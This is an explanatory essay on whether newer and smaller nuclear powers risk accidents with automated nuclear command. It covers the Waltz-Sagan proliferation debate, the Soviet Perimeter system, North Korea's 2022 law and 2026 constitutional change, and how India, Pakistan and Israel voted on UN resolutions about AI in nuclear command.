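# Are newer and smaller nuclear powers more likely to have accidents with automated nuclear command?

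## What do optimists and pessimists about new nuclear states disagree on?

Scholars of international security have argued since the early 1980s over whether newer nuclear states are more likely than the first five to start a nuclear war or get into one by mistake. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union (whose arsenal passed to Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb by 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired theirs later, bringing the current total to nine. South Africa also built a few bombs after the first five but then dismantled them.

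Proliferation optimists think the gradual spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely, because everyone can see how destructive it would be. Proliferation pessimists think failings inside the organisations that hold the weapons will lead to accidents and to failures of deterrence (dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening punishment). This disagreement now also matters for automated command, in which a machine takes over at least one decision from people between the warning of an attack and the launch of a response. Whether such a system would have more accidents in Pakistan or North Korea than in the United States depends partly on how well Pakistani or North Korean officers look after nuclear weapons.

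### The debate since 1981

The optimists' basic idea is that the prospect of nuclear strikes might make statesmen determined to avoid war. The economist Jacob Viner was already speculating about this in November 1945, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023). In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than a fast spread or none at all.

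Waltz argued that leaders with conventional armies go to war because they expect to win with acceptable losses, and that they are often wrong. Nuclear weapons make the potential losses obvious. A leader who could lose one city, or ten, can see that war is a bad gamble even without an accurate count of the enemy's warheads. Waltz didn't think leaders had to be especially rational. They only had to be averse to catastrophic risk, and he thought any ruler who wanted a country left to rule would be. He did oppose the rapid spread of nuclear weapons, because he thought states need time to learn to live with them.

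Early critics of Waltz's theory mostly answered that the next nuclear rivals would be neighbours that had recently fought wars. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought these critics had offered no alternative theory, and tried to supply one in a 1994 article, "The Perils of Proliferation". His revised version of that article, the chapter *More Will Be Worse* (2003), is the main statement of the pessimist case. Sagan and Waltz published their essays and rebuttals in a joint book in 1995, with enlarged editions in 2003 and 2012. They replied jointly to a critique of the third edition in *Political Scientists and Historians in Search of the Bomb*.

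Sagan's pessimism draws on organisation theory. People in large organisations cannot consider everything, so they follow standard procedures, settle for the first acceptable option and look for information where they have looked before. Theorists call this bounded rationality. Units within an organisation also have their own interests in budgets, promotions or independence, and what suits a bomber command may not suit the air force, let alone the country. Sagan expects armed forces to show both faults unless civilians control them firmly through checks and balances. Many new nuclear states lack that control. In some, soldiers govern or strongly influence policy. In others, civilian rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, and professional competence suffers.

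Sagan grants that leaders want to avoid nuclear war. In *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, a review of two decades of this literature, Knopf (2002) says optimists and pessimists disagree about the gap between what leaders intend and what happens.

### New states and small arsenals

The new nuclear states are those that acquired nuclear weapons after the first five: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and, until it disarmed, South Africa. *Waltz Responds* cites President Kennedy's 1963 speculation that fifteen to twenty countries would be able to deploy nuclear weapons by 1975. That forecast was far too high, so any generalisation about new nuclear states rests on five cases.

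All the new nuclear states have, or had, a small arsenal, meaning one of up to a few hundred warheads. Britain and France also have small arsenals, but they have decades more experience than most of the newcomers, so "small" does not always mean "new". Israel counts as a new nuclear state, but according to the historian Avner Cohen, whom Knopf cites, it put together two improvised weapons just before the 1967 war, which gives it almost sixty years of experience.

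Newness and a small arsenal are likely to cause different problems. New nuclear states lack experience, which they may gain with time. States with small arsenals have fewer weapons to guard, and the political scientist Jordan Seng has argued that this makes command easier for them. But they would also have fewer weapons left after an attack, and time alone doesn't change that. Even Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, called the net effect of size uncertain, observing that small arsenals are both more vulnerable to attacks on the weapons themselves and less able to carry out such attacks.

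### No preventive war

Optimists and pessimists judge the stability of deterrence by much the same conditions. Sagan's version has three: no state may start a preventive war while its rival is still arming, both rivals must have forces that would survive a first strike, and nobody may set off or launch a weapon by accident or without authority.

Waltz drew up his own list a little differently in 1981. He discussed preventive war separately and set two requirements for a nuclear force. Part of it should appear able to survive an attack, and its survival should not require firing early in response to what might be a false alarm. This matters for automated command because a state that could save its missiles only by launching them within minutes of a warning would fail the optimist's own test.

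A preventive war is an attack on a weaker state before it grows strong, whereas a pre-emptive strike aims to blunt an attack that seems imminent. Waltz thought preventive war was a bad choice at every stage of a rival's nuclear programme. Early on, the attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation, but unless it destroys the victim's whole potential to build a bomb, it must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Waltz thought Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in June 1981 had only made Arab states more determined and more secretive. Later, the attacker cannot be sure that the victim has no bomb, and Waltz thought this doubt was enough to deter an attack. A bomb can work without a prior test, as the Hiroshima weapon did, and Egypt could not tell whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty.

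Sagan replied that the Soviet bomb had not stopped American generals from considering preventive war. He argued that officers are more inclined than civilians to think war is inevitable and therefore better fought now than later. He said they also prefer offensive plans, which give them the initiative, and see managing the peace afterward as someone else's job. In August 1953, four years after the Soviet Union got the bomb, General Nathan Twining, chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in a memorandum that the country was on "a suicidal path" if it let the Soviet Union build a force able to destroy the United States. President Eisenhower rejected this thinking, partly because he could not see what anyone would do with a ruined Soviet Union after defeating it.

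Sagan treats this as evidence of advocacy and does not claim that the United States came close to attacking. It still shows that a rival's small arsenal did not frighten some very senior officers, and that civilians refused to attack. The pattern is less clear in South Asia. Pakistan's army has ruled the country for about half its history and runs the nuclear programme, whereas India has kept its soldiers under strict civilian control. Yet Sagan's best example comes from India. Citing the account of a senior colleague and another general's memoirs, he argues that the army chief Krishnaswami Sundarji designed a huge exercise in 1986–87, called Brasstacks, to provoke Pakistan and gain a pretext for destroying its nuclear programme. Devin Hagerty, an optimist scholar, had interpreted Brasstacks as an ordinary exercise that Pakistan mistook for something worse. In both accounts, India's civilian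 leaders decided against an attack.

### Forces that survive a first strike

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. If both rivals have one, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to launch in a hurry.

Waltz argues that a state needs little to maintain such a force, because warheads are small and light and so easy to hide and move. An attacker would have to be certain how many there were, where each one was, and that none would be moved or fired before the strike landed. When the United States considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of them but would not guarantee the rest. A minor nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours imagine it had more. Waltz asks whether Libya would attack Israel's weapons if two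 surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

Sagan accepts that a state could protect its nuclear weapons from attack, but doubts that its armed forces would do so if left to themselves. Concrete shelters and dispersal cost money that officers would rather spend on aircraft and missiles. New ways of basing weapons threaten established services and habits. Commanders who expect to strike first see little point in preparing to survive a strike. Even when units are hidden, anyone who watches their routines for long enough can find them.

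His American evidence is good. In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, planned to move its aircraft in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have caught them on the ground. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation saw the danger, but the plan changed only after they took their concerns to officials above the command. The US Navy's leaders did not want the missile submarine, which became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its submarines through an undersea cable and marked the spot with a beach sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable.

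Sagan's main example among the poorer nuclear powers is China, which tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. He blames the delay on military preferences as well as technical trouble and the Cultural Revolution. The case can also support Waltz, since nobody attacked China during the years its force was vulnerable. The Soviet military did prepare for a possible strike in 1969, but the Politburo did not approve it. Fear of Chinese retaliation may have been one reason, but according to Sagan, an American nuclear alert was another. Sagan better explains how slowly the Chinese force became safe, though Waltz is more convincing that a force may not need much safety.

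### No accidents and no unauthorised launch

The last condition concerns nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and communication links through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sends the order, and prevents unauthorized use. It depends heavily on early-warning radars and satellites, which are meant to detect an attack while there is still time to respond.

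Everyone who designs a nuclear command system faces the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority gives the order and must never detonate or launch otherwise, but meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. Knopf explains the trade-off using the work of the political scientist Peter Feaver. A government that fears unauthorised use will limit control to a few people, but an enemy who kills them may leave the whole force unable to fire, so that it "fails impotent". If the government spreads authority more widely, the force can still retaliate, but it may "fail deadly" because someone fires without an order. Designers can make both risks small but cannot eliminate both.

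Pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises subordinate officers in advance to launch under stated conditions, is one way of leaning towards "always". In the best-documented example in Sagan's chapter, Saddam Hussein authorised senior officers during the Gulf War of 1990–91 to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They could have taken a sudden loss of all communication with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker outside Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington to ask whether it was nuclear. Iraqi officers might have suspected the same, with less opportunity to check. Saddam's instruction was in effect a rule of the form "if these signs appear and no order comes, fire", which an engineer could also write into a machine.

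De-mating, by contrast, tends to lower the risk. It means storing warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them, so that a launch takes time and the cooperation of several groups of people. Sagan, the leading pessimist, approved of this practice and wrote that the United States and Russia should become more like some new nuclear states, with very small forces, separated components and civilian custody of the warheads. He thought a state's safety problems would stay largely dormant as long as it did not deploy assembled weapons. His forecast of trouble therefore applies once a state puts warheads on its missiles, as it must if a machine is to launch them quickly.

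In a brief discussion of accidents, Waltz wrote that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take good care of their weapons, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation. He argued that they will have competent scientists and engineers, because they could not build a bomb without them. He added that the older powers had kept control in their own early years, when their forces were crude and relations between them were at their worst.

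Sagan objects that a state with an incentive to be careful may still not know how. He draws on normal accident theory, the claim that serious accidents are unavoidable in complex, closely linked systems, and gives reasons why newcomers should fare worse than the superpowers did. Some cannot afford good safety devices. Most built their weapons in secret, which prevents inspection and debate, and their engineers find it harder to develop safe designs without full-scale tests. Rivals such as India and Pakistan share a border, so they start out with very little time to judge a warning, whereas Washington and Moscow had hours in the bomber age and about thirty minutes in the 1960s. Leaders who fear for their own survival may pre-delegate launch authority. Political unrest may lead to fighting near a weapons base or to warheads being moved in haste.

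Some of these reasons are better supported than others. The geography is known, and experience won't change it. The expectation of pre-delegation rests on a single analogy with Iraq, and Sagan admits that he lacks detailed information about what new nuclear states have decided.

### The "tough test" and the charge of ethnocentrism

Sagan's argument is about Pakistan and North Korea, but much of his evidence comes from the United States, partly because far more is known about American operations. He also calls the United States a "tough test" of his theory, because a highly professional military under strong civilian control should be least prone to the failings he describes. If these failings occur even in the American forces, they are likely to be worse elsewhere.

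Safety failures occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that the officers could launch them on their own. Investigators looked into this after the crisis, and someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. On 28 October, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Its staff learned only after nothing exploded that a radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack.

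These cases tell us about new nuclear states only if the failings came from how military organisations in general behave. Some of them surely did. But the American force of 1962 was also large, complicated and on high alert, and a state with twenty warheads in locked storage would avoid whatever problems those features caused. The cases are therefore good evidence against the idea that national interest alone keeps weapons safe, but weaker evidence for ranking countries by accident risk.

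Waltz also saw ethnocentrism in fears about new nuclear states. Many Westerners, he wrote, seemed to view the people of the Third World in the old imperial manner, as "lesser breeds without the law", in Kipling's phrase. "As is usual with ethnocentric views," he added, "speculation takes the place of evidence." As evidence of restraint, he cited Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain once British military intervention seemed possible, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who kept his 1977 border clashes with Egypt from getting out of hand. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and Waltz could think of no government that would put so many at risk to destroy Israel.

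This objection works against people who expect foreign leaders to be mad, but Sagan is not one of them. He wrote in 2001 that pessimists of his kind do not claim that Indian or Pakistani statesmen are irrational, and his most embarrassing stories are about Americans and Russians. The objection has some force against his further claim that organisations in new nuclear states will fail more often, because that claim relies on generalisations about weak civilian governments and meddling armies. India and Pakistan have opposite traditions of civilian control, so no single description fits all the new nuclear states well, and anyone making the comparison has to make it country by country.

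### Why a better theory does not settle the matter

By 2002 several scholars had compared the two theories with the history of new nuclear rivals and declared Waltz the winner, since no nuclear war had occurred. Knopf agreed that the record so far fitted the optimists' predictions better, but denied that this settled what governments should do. Social scientists prefer whichever theory is right more often, but policymakers must also consider the exceptions. A theory that predicted peace correctly 99.5 per cent of the time would, as Feaver had remarked, rank among the best in social science, but it would still be wrong in the other 0.5 per cent of cases. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, made the same point in *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk. He called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only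 once and Waltz every time.

Knopf also suggested that the two theories need not compete. Most governments may behave much as Waltz expects most of the time, with organisational failings accounting for the rare exceptions. Fear makes leaders cautious, but it also makes them look for ways to limit the damage if deterrence fails. Waltz held that nobody would strike first if it meant losing half a dozen cities. Knopf answered that a leader convinced that an attack is coming may see the choice as one between losing six cities and losing twelve, and may then rationally strike first. The temptation is greatest against a small arsenal, because a first strike could destroy half or two-thirds of an enemy's ten or twenty weapons, while the same effort would barely reduce an arsenal of thousands.

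A small nuclear state has good reason to fear a disarming strike, and so to want automated command that can retaliate without depending on a few people staying alive and in contact. If Knopf is right, such a system could make an enemy more careful most of the time and still one day turn a false warning into a war. Evidence that it usually deters would not show that it was worth the risk. That would require some estimate of how often the system would go wrong and how much conventional war it would prevent.

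## What would automated launch look like, and has any small nuclear power built it?

No public evidence shows that a small nuclear power has built a machine that can launch nuclear weapons or decide who may launch them. North Korea's stated policy comes closest, because a 2022 law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system in the 1980s, and most discussion of what a newer state might build starts from that example.

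### What a machine could take over

Between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a missile there are several jobs to do, and a machine could do any of them:

- Detecting an attack. Radars, satellites or ground sensors pick up signals, and a computer sorts missiles and explosions from everything else.
- Advising. A computer estimates how big the attack is and where it will land, and may list or rank the possible responses.
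- Transmitting orders. Once a leader has decided, machines encode the order, send it by several routes and check at the other end that it is genuine.
- Transferring launch authority. A machine concludes, by rules that someone set in advance, that the leaders are dead or out of reach, and gives other people the power to launch.
- Launching. The machine fires the weapons itself.

Not all of this is automated command. A machine that sends orders faster makes no decisions for people. One that classifies a radar track as an incoming missile does make a judgement for them, but the leader can still reject it. Automatically transferring authority goes further because the machine determines who can order a launch, although people still have to fire the weapons. Automatic launch removes those people too, so no one can refuse to fire.

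*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says many countries have already automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. They don't think this is bad in itself, since good automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. They distinguish this automation from nuclear-armed drones or torpedoes, which carry the weapon but may play no part in deciding whether to use it.

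Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish rule-based systems from machine learning. Rule-based systems follow if-then instructions written by experts, and armed forces have used them for decades, including in nuclear operations. These systems work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought machine-learning systems were too easy to fool to be used in nuclear operations without human control, and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt them slowly. AI has improved enormously since then, but a state that wanted automatic retaliation would not need machine learning, as the Soviet designers used if-then rules.

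### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, brought it to wide attention in the *New York Times* in 1993. The fullest popular accounts are David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and Nicholas Thompson's article in *Wired*, both published in 2009. Both journalists relied on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, so their agreement on a point is not quite independent confirmation.

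In Thompson's account Perimeter worked as follows:

1. The system lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis.
2. It then watched a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it found them, it checked whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still worked.
4. If they did, and a further period passed without more signs of attack, it assumed that living officials could order retaliation themselves, and shut down. Thompson put this delay at probably fifteen minutes to an hour.
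5. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The officers in the bunker could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The United States kept similar rockets until 1991, but only to relay orders that people had given.

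On this description, Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of launch authority and much of the transmission of orders. It left the decision to launch to a few officers, possibly quite junior, who would have just lost contact with everyone above them.

The accounts conflict on how much those officers had to decide. In Hoffman's version, they checked for themselves whether the leadership had given permission beforehand, whether they had lost contact with it, and whether there had been nuclear explosions. If all three conditions held, they were to launch. This version is less automated than Thompson's, but it may not give the officers much more discretion, since people trained to follow a checklist may not feel free to ignore it. Yarynich regarded their presence as a safeguard, but it has never been tested in a real attack.

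Accounts also differ over whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered one but the leadership backed away from it. John Hines heard conflicting accounts when he interviewed former Soviet officials for a Pentagon study published in 1995. Viktor Surikov, a former senior figure at a missile research institute, told him that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Others described an automatic trigger as a working system. Writers add to the confusion by using the name "Dead Hand" for both the automatic scheme and Perimeter. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but this did not settle how much of it was automatic.

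A small nuclear power could probably build something similar. It would need sensors, a few reliable communication links, a bunker and a way to send launch orders to the launchers, none of which requires a large arsenal or advanced computing. Truck-mounted missiles would be harder to reach with those orders than missiles in silos, but technical difficulty is not a strong reason to rule out such a system.

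A state can also prepare for the death of its leaders without automation. A new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, to hold fire or to use his own judgement. This form of pre-delegation shows how a state with a small arsenal can rely entirely on people for assured retaliation.

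### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea's parliament unanimously passed a law on nuclear policy on 8 September 2022. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic research institute IFANS, calls it the most significant update to the country's nuclear weapons law in almost a decade. The previous law, from 2013, allowed nuclear use only on the final order of the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un.

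The new law kept Kim's sole authority but added a provision in case he could not exercise it. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance", a phrase that the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes and many shorter reports omit.

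This condition is much looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet system needed evidence of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff. A conventional attack could satisfy the North Korean clause, and the command system need only be in danger. But the clause does not specify who or what would judge that the condition had been met, or how the order would reach the missiles, so it is not detailed enough to build an automated system from.

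Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought at the time that a technical system like the Soviet one was unlikely. He expected North Korea to rely on "organizational steps" instead, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law*. For instance, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died during a conflict, which would authorise the release of weapons. On his reading, "automatically" means without a fresh order from Kim. He thought the provision was meant to tell Washington and Seoul that killing the leadership would not spare them retaliation.

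Panda was saying what he expected, not reporting inside knowledge. But his reading fits the phrase about an advance plan well, since sealed orders are decided in advance. The threat is also useful to North Korea whether or not any machine exists. Three years earlier, Horowitz and colleagues had observed that states might automate launch, "or threaten to automate" it, to gain a coercive advantage. The 2022 text is therefore good evidence that North Korea wants its enemies to believe in automatic retaliation, but it tells us little about how North Korea would carry it out.

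### The "nuclear trigger" drills

In March 2023 North Korean state media described Haekbangashoe, or "nuclear trigger", as an integrated system for managing nuclear weapons. They said that drills simulating a nuclear counterattack earlier that month had shown it to be reliable and safe. One drill ended with a missile detonating a mock warhead 800 metres above its target.

In April 2024 state media reported the first drill to bring units armed with very large rocket launchers into the system. After an alarm called "Volcano Alert", the units practised the procedures for switching to a nuclear counterattack and fired four rockets at an island about 350 kilometres away. A similar exercise followed in May 2025.

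These descriptions are of a system that mainly passes alarms and orders down to crews, who then carry them out, although its name sounds like a doomsday machine. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), which puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, also interprets the country's simulated strikes as practice in command and in authenticating orders, which crews would need to do only if a person might have given the order. North Korea could later attach an automatic trigger to such a network, and outsiders might not notice, but nothing in the published accounts of the drills indicates that it has.

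### What changed in March 2026

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026, and the text became public in May through South Korea's Unification Ministry. Many news reports then presented a sentence that North Korea had published in 2022 as a newly adopted automatic nuclear response to Kim's death. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un*, for example, quoted the sentence about striking "automatically and immediately" from an "updated Article 3" of the nuclear policy law and described a constitutional "dead hand". The quoted sentence differs from the 2022 version only in small ways that could come from translation.

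The headline of Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes a similar mistake, although the article correctly attributes the sentence to the policy law. The constitutional change was elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new constitutional articles side by side, so readers can compare them with the law.

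| Text | Who commands nuclear weapons | Provision for an attack on the command system |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy law, 2022 | Kim, with help from a command body whose members he appoints | An "automatic" strike under a plan decided in advance |
| Constitution of 2023, Article 103 | Kim commands all armed forces; no separate mention of nuclear forces | None |
| Constitution of 2026, Article 89 | Kim commands the nuclear forces and may delegate their use to the state nuclear command organisation | None |

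So the constitution now mentions nuclear command explicitly and allows Kim to delegate it. The word "automatically" does not appear in Article 89.

Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges it highly probable that nothing changed in practice, because plans for handing over authority had most likely existed for years and were already part of the 2022 law. The explicit wording is new, but 38 North is more convincing on the substance, because a plan that takes effect when Kim's control is in danger must already have given someone else a role. Bulin links the amendment to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events came too late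 to explain the 2022 clause, though they may explain why North Korea publicised its arrangements.

The delegation is also optional. The institute's commentary paraphrases the article as saying the chairman "should" delegate, but its translation uses "may", and 38 North reads it that way too. 38 North interprets the provision as covering a counterstrike after an attack on the leadership. The translated article contains no such limit, so on its face Kim could delegate at any time, including before a war.

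Either way, Article 89 gives authority to a military command whose members Kim has chosen. This is pre-delegation, or at least permission for it, and not machine launch. Officers may misread what has happened to their capital, a danger Sagan saw in Saddam Hussein's 1991 instructions, but they could also hesitate. The Institute for the Study of War acknowledges that it is unclear whether Kim would hand over the authority. It also reports that he told a party congress in 2026 to develop AI for national defence, with no stated connection to nuclear command. There is no public evidence that North Korea has automated either the transfer of authority or the launch.

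### India and Pakistan

The clearest official statements from other new nuclear states are their votes on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. India, Pakistan and China abstained, while Israel, North Korea, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

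A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a state has automated anything. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the text understated the benefits of AI, but in the same statement it repeated the three countries' commitment to human control over nuclear use. The resolution covered the whole command system, including warning sensors and communications, so a government could oppose it and still want a person to make every launch decision.

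Pakistan told the committee debating the draft that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. It still abstained, because the draft left out the dangers of AI outside nuclear command, such as autonomous conventional weapons and software that advises commanders, and did not account for how differently nuclear states treat secrecy about their command systems. Pakistan did vote for the paragraph warning that malfunctions, intrusion and biased or false AI outputs could lead to accidental nuclear use. A month earlier, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had told the Security Council that AI applications "without meaningful human control should be prohibited", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reported. The National Command Authority, a committee of senior ministers and military chiefs,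 holds authority over Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that a machine can exercise or transfer that authority.

India took nearly the same position on the launch decision. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) declared that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". But it added that AI might improve nuclear command systems, that states did not yet agree on the basic concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the commitment at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) argues that the commitment follows from India's no-first-use policy, which depends on political leaders deciding deliberately.

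India's published doctrine allows only the political leadership, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, to authorise a nuclear strike. In January 2003 the government also announced that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation. India has therefore prepared for the loss of its leaders, apparently by naming successors. There is no public evidence that India has automated the succession or the launch.

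The Indian and Pakistani assurances, if true, rule out launch by a machine, but they still allow a machine to detect an attack, recommend a response or determine that the prime minister is dead. Neither government has said which of these tasks it would automate. Even a government with a copy of Perimeter could truthfully promise that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because officers in a bunker would make that decision. India's interest in better command systems probably concerns warning and communications.

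### Israel's silence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has published no nuclear doctrine and no account of who could order their use. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a disarmament group's record of the meetings, lists no explanation of vote on the resolution from Israel or North Korea. Both also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations account of the session. The United States and Russia voted against it too, so opposition to this resolution was not limited to the newer nuclear powers either.

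There is no public evidence of automated nuclear command in Israel, but Israel does not discuss its arsenal, so the lack of evidence means less than it would in a more open country. Outsiders looking for automation in India can at least compare new announcements with its published doctrine, but they have nothing to compare for Israel.

The General Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear weapons and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WGAU.

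## Could automated retaliation make a small arsenal more stable?

Automated retaliation could make a small arsenal more stable if it replaced a plan to launch at the first warning of attack. A state whose weapons can already survive a strike would benefit less, because it would gain little deterrence and add a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. Very few scholars recommend such a system, but a serious argument for it starts from the same premises as Waltz's.

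### The case for a machine that retaliates

A small nuclear power attacked by a stronger enemy could be unable to retaliate even if some of its missiles survive, because everyone who could order a launch may be dead or out of contact. Strategists call an attack on the leadership a decapitation strike. It could look attractive against North Korea, where one man controls the nuclear weapons, because finding him may be easier than finding every missile truck.

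Automation makes a launch order more likely to get through if an attack kills the leaders. Suppose a state has ten missiles, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed in an attack. The chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent. If a launch order has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through once the leaders are dead, the attacker faces a 20 per cent risk of retaliation. If automation raised the order's chances to 95 per cent, the risk would rise to 62 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that automation could make a large difference where command is the weak point. But it could not raise the risk above 65 per cent in this example, because it does not protect the missiles.

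Leaders may also be less likely to fire early on an uncertain warning if they believe that the machine will retaliate after their deaths. An enemy who knows this has less reason to strike first to prevent a hasty launch. Waltz required that a force not depend on early firing for its survival, and a machine that lets leaders wait would seem to help meet that requirement.

Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to "use or lose" their weapons when a warning was ambiguous. That would explain why Moscow never told Washington about it. This reasoning applies less well to a small arsenal. The Soviet Union had so many missiles that some would almost certainly have survived an attack, so its leaders mainly needed to know that someone would fire them. A leader with ten missiles may trust the system completely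 and still want to launch early, because an attack could destroy nearly all of them.

Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made a similar case for the United States in 2019. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving too little time to respond to an attack, and that the country needed a "dead hand". *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described a harsh response from Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, who objected largely because taking people out of the decision might cause an accidental launch. The proposal would make more sense for a state with a few land-based missiles and an enemy next door than for the United States, which has missile submarines at sea.

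Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, divide this literature into "nuclear automation optimists and pessimists". These labels are separate from the older ones, so someone can be an optimist about proliferation and a pessimist about automating nuclear weapons without contradiction. Schwartz and Horowitz also find that even relative optimists about automation nearly all see substantial risk in removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of the benefits these optimists hope for come from other uses of automation, such as processing warning data faster. Schwartz and Horowitz note that faster processing is less useful against an enemy with a small arsenal, since there is less data to process. India would therefore gain less from it when watching Pakistan than the United States would when watching Russia.

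### Launch on warning, pre-delegation and automation

A government that fears a disarming strike has alternatives to automated retaliation. It can launch on warning, firing while the enemy's missiles are still on their way, or it can pre-delegate launch authority to officers, who would decide after the attack whether to retaliate.

| | Launch on warning | Pre-delegation | Automated retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
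| Who decides | The leader, within minutes | Officers, often without contact with the capital | The leader, in advance, by setting a rule that the machine applies |
| What it demands of people | Judging an uncertain warning very quickly | Loyalty, good information, and willingness to fire only when justified | Foreseeing the circumstances, and switching the system on and off at the right times |
| How it goes wrong | The leader answers an attack that isn't happening | Officers fire without cause, or refuse to fire | Something other than an attack satisfies the rule |
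| Last chance to stop a mistake | Before the leader gives the order | While the officers hesitate | Only if someone can still override the machine |

The best-known false warning shows how little room for error launch on warning can leave. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought the attack was about as likely to be real as not, but he reported a malfunction. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre write in War on the Rocks that he was suspicious because there were so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them. Officers in India or Pakistan would have less time to check a warning against other evidence.

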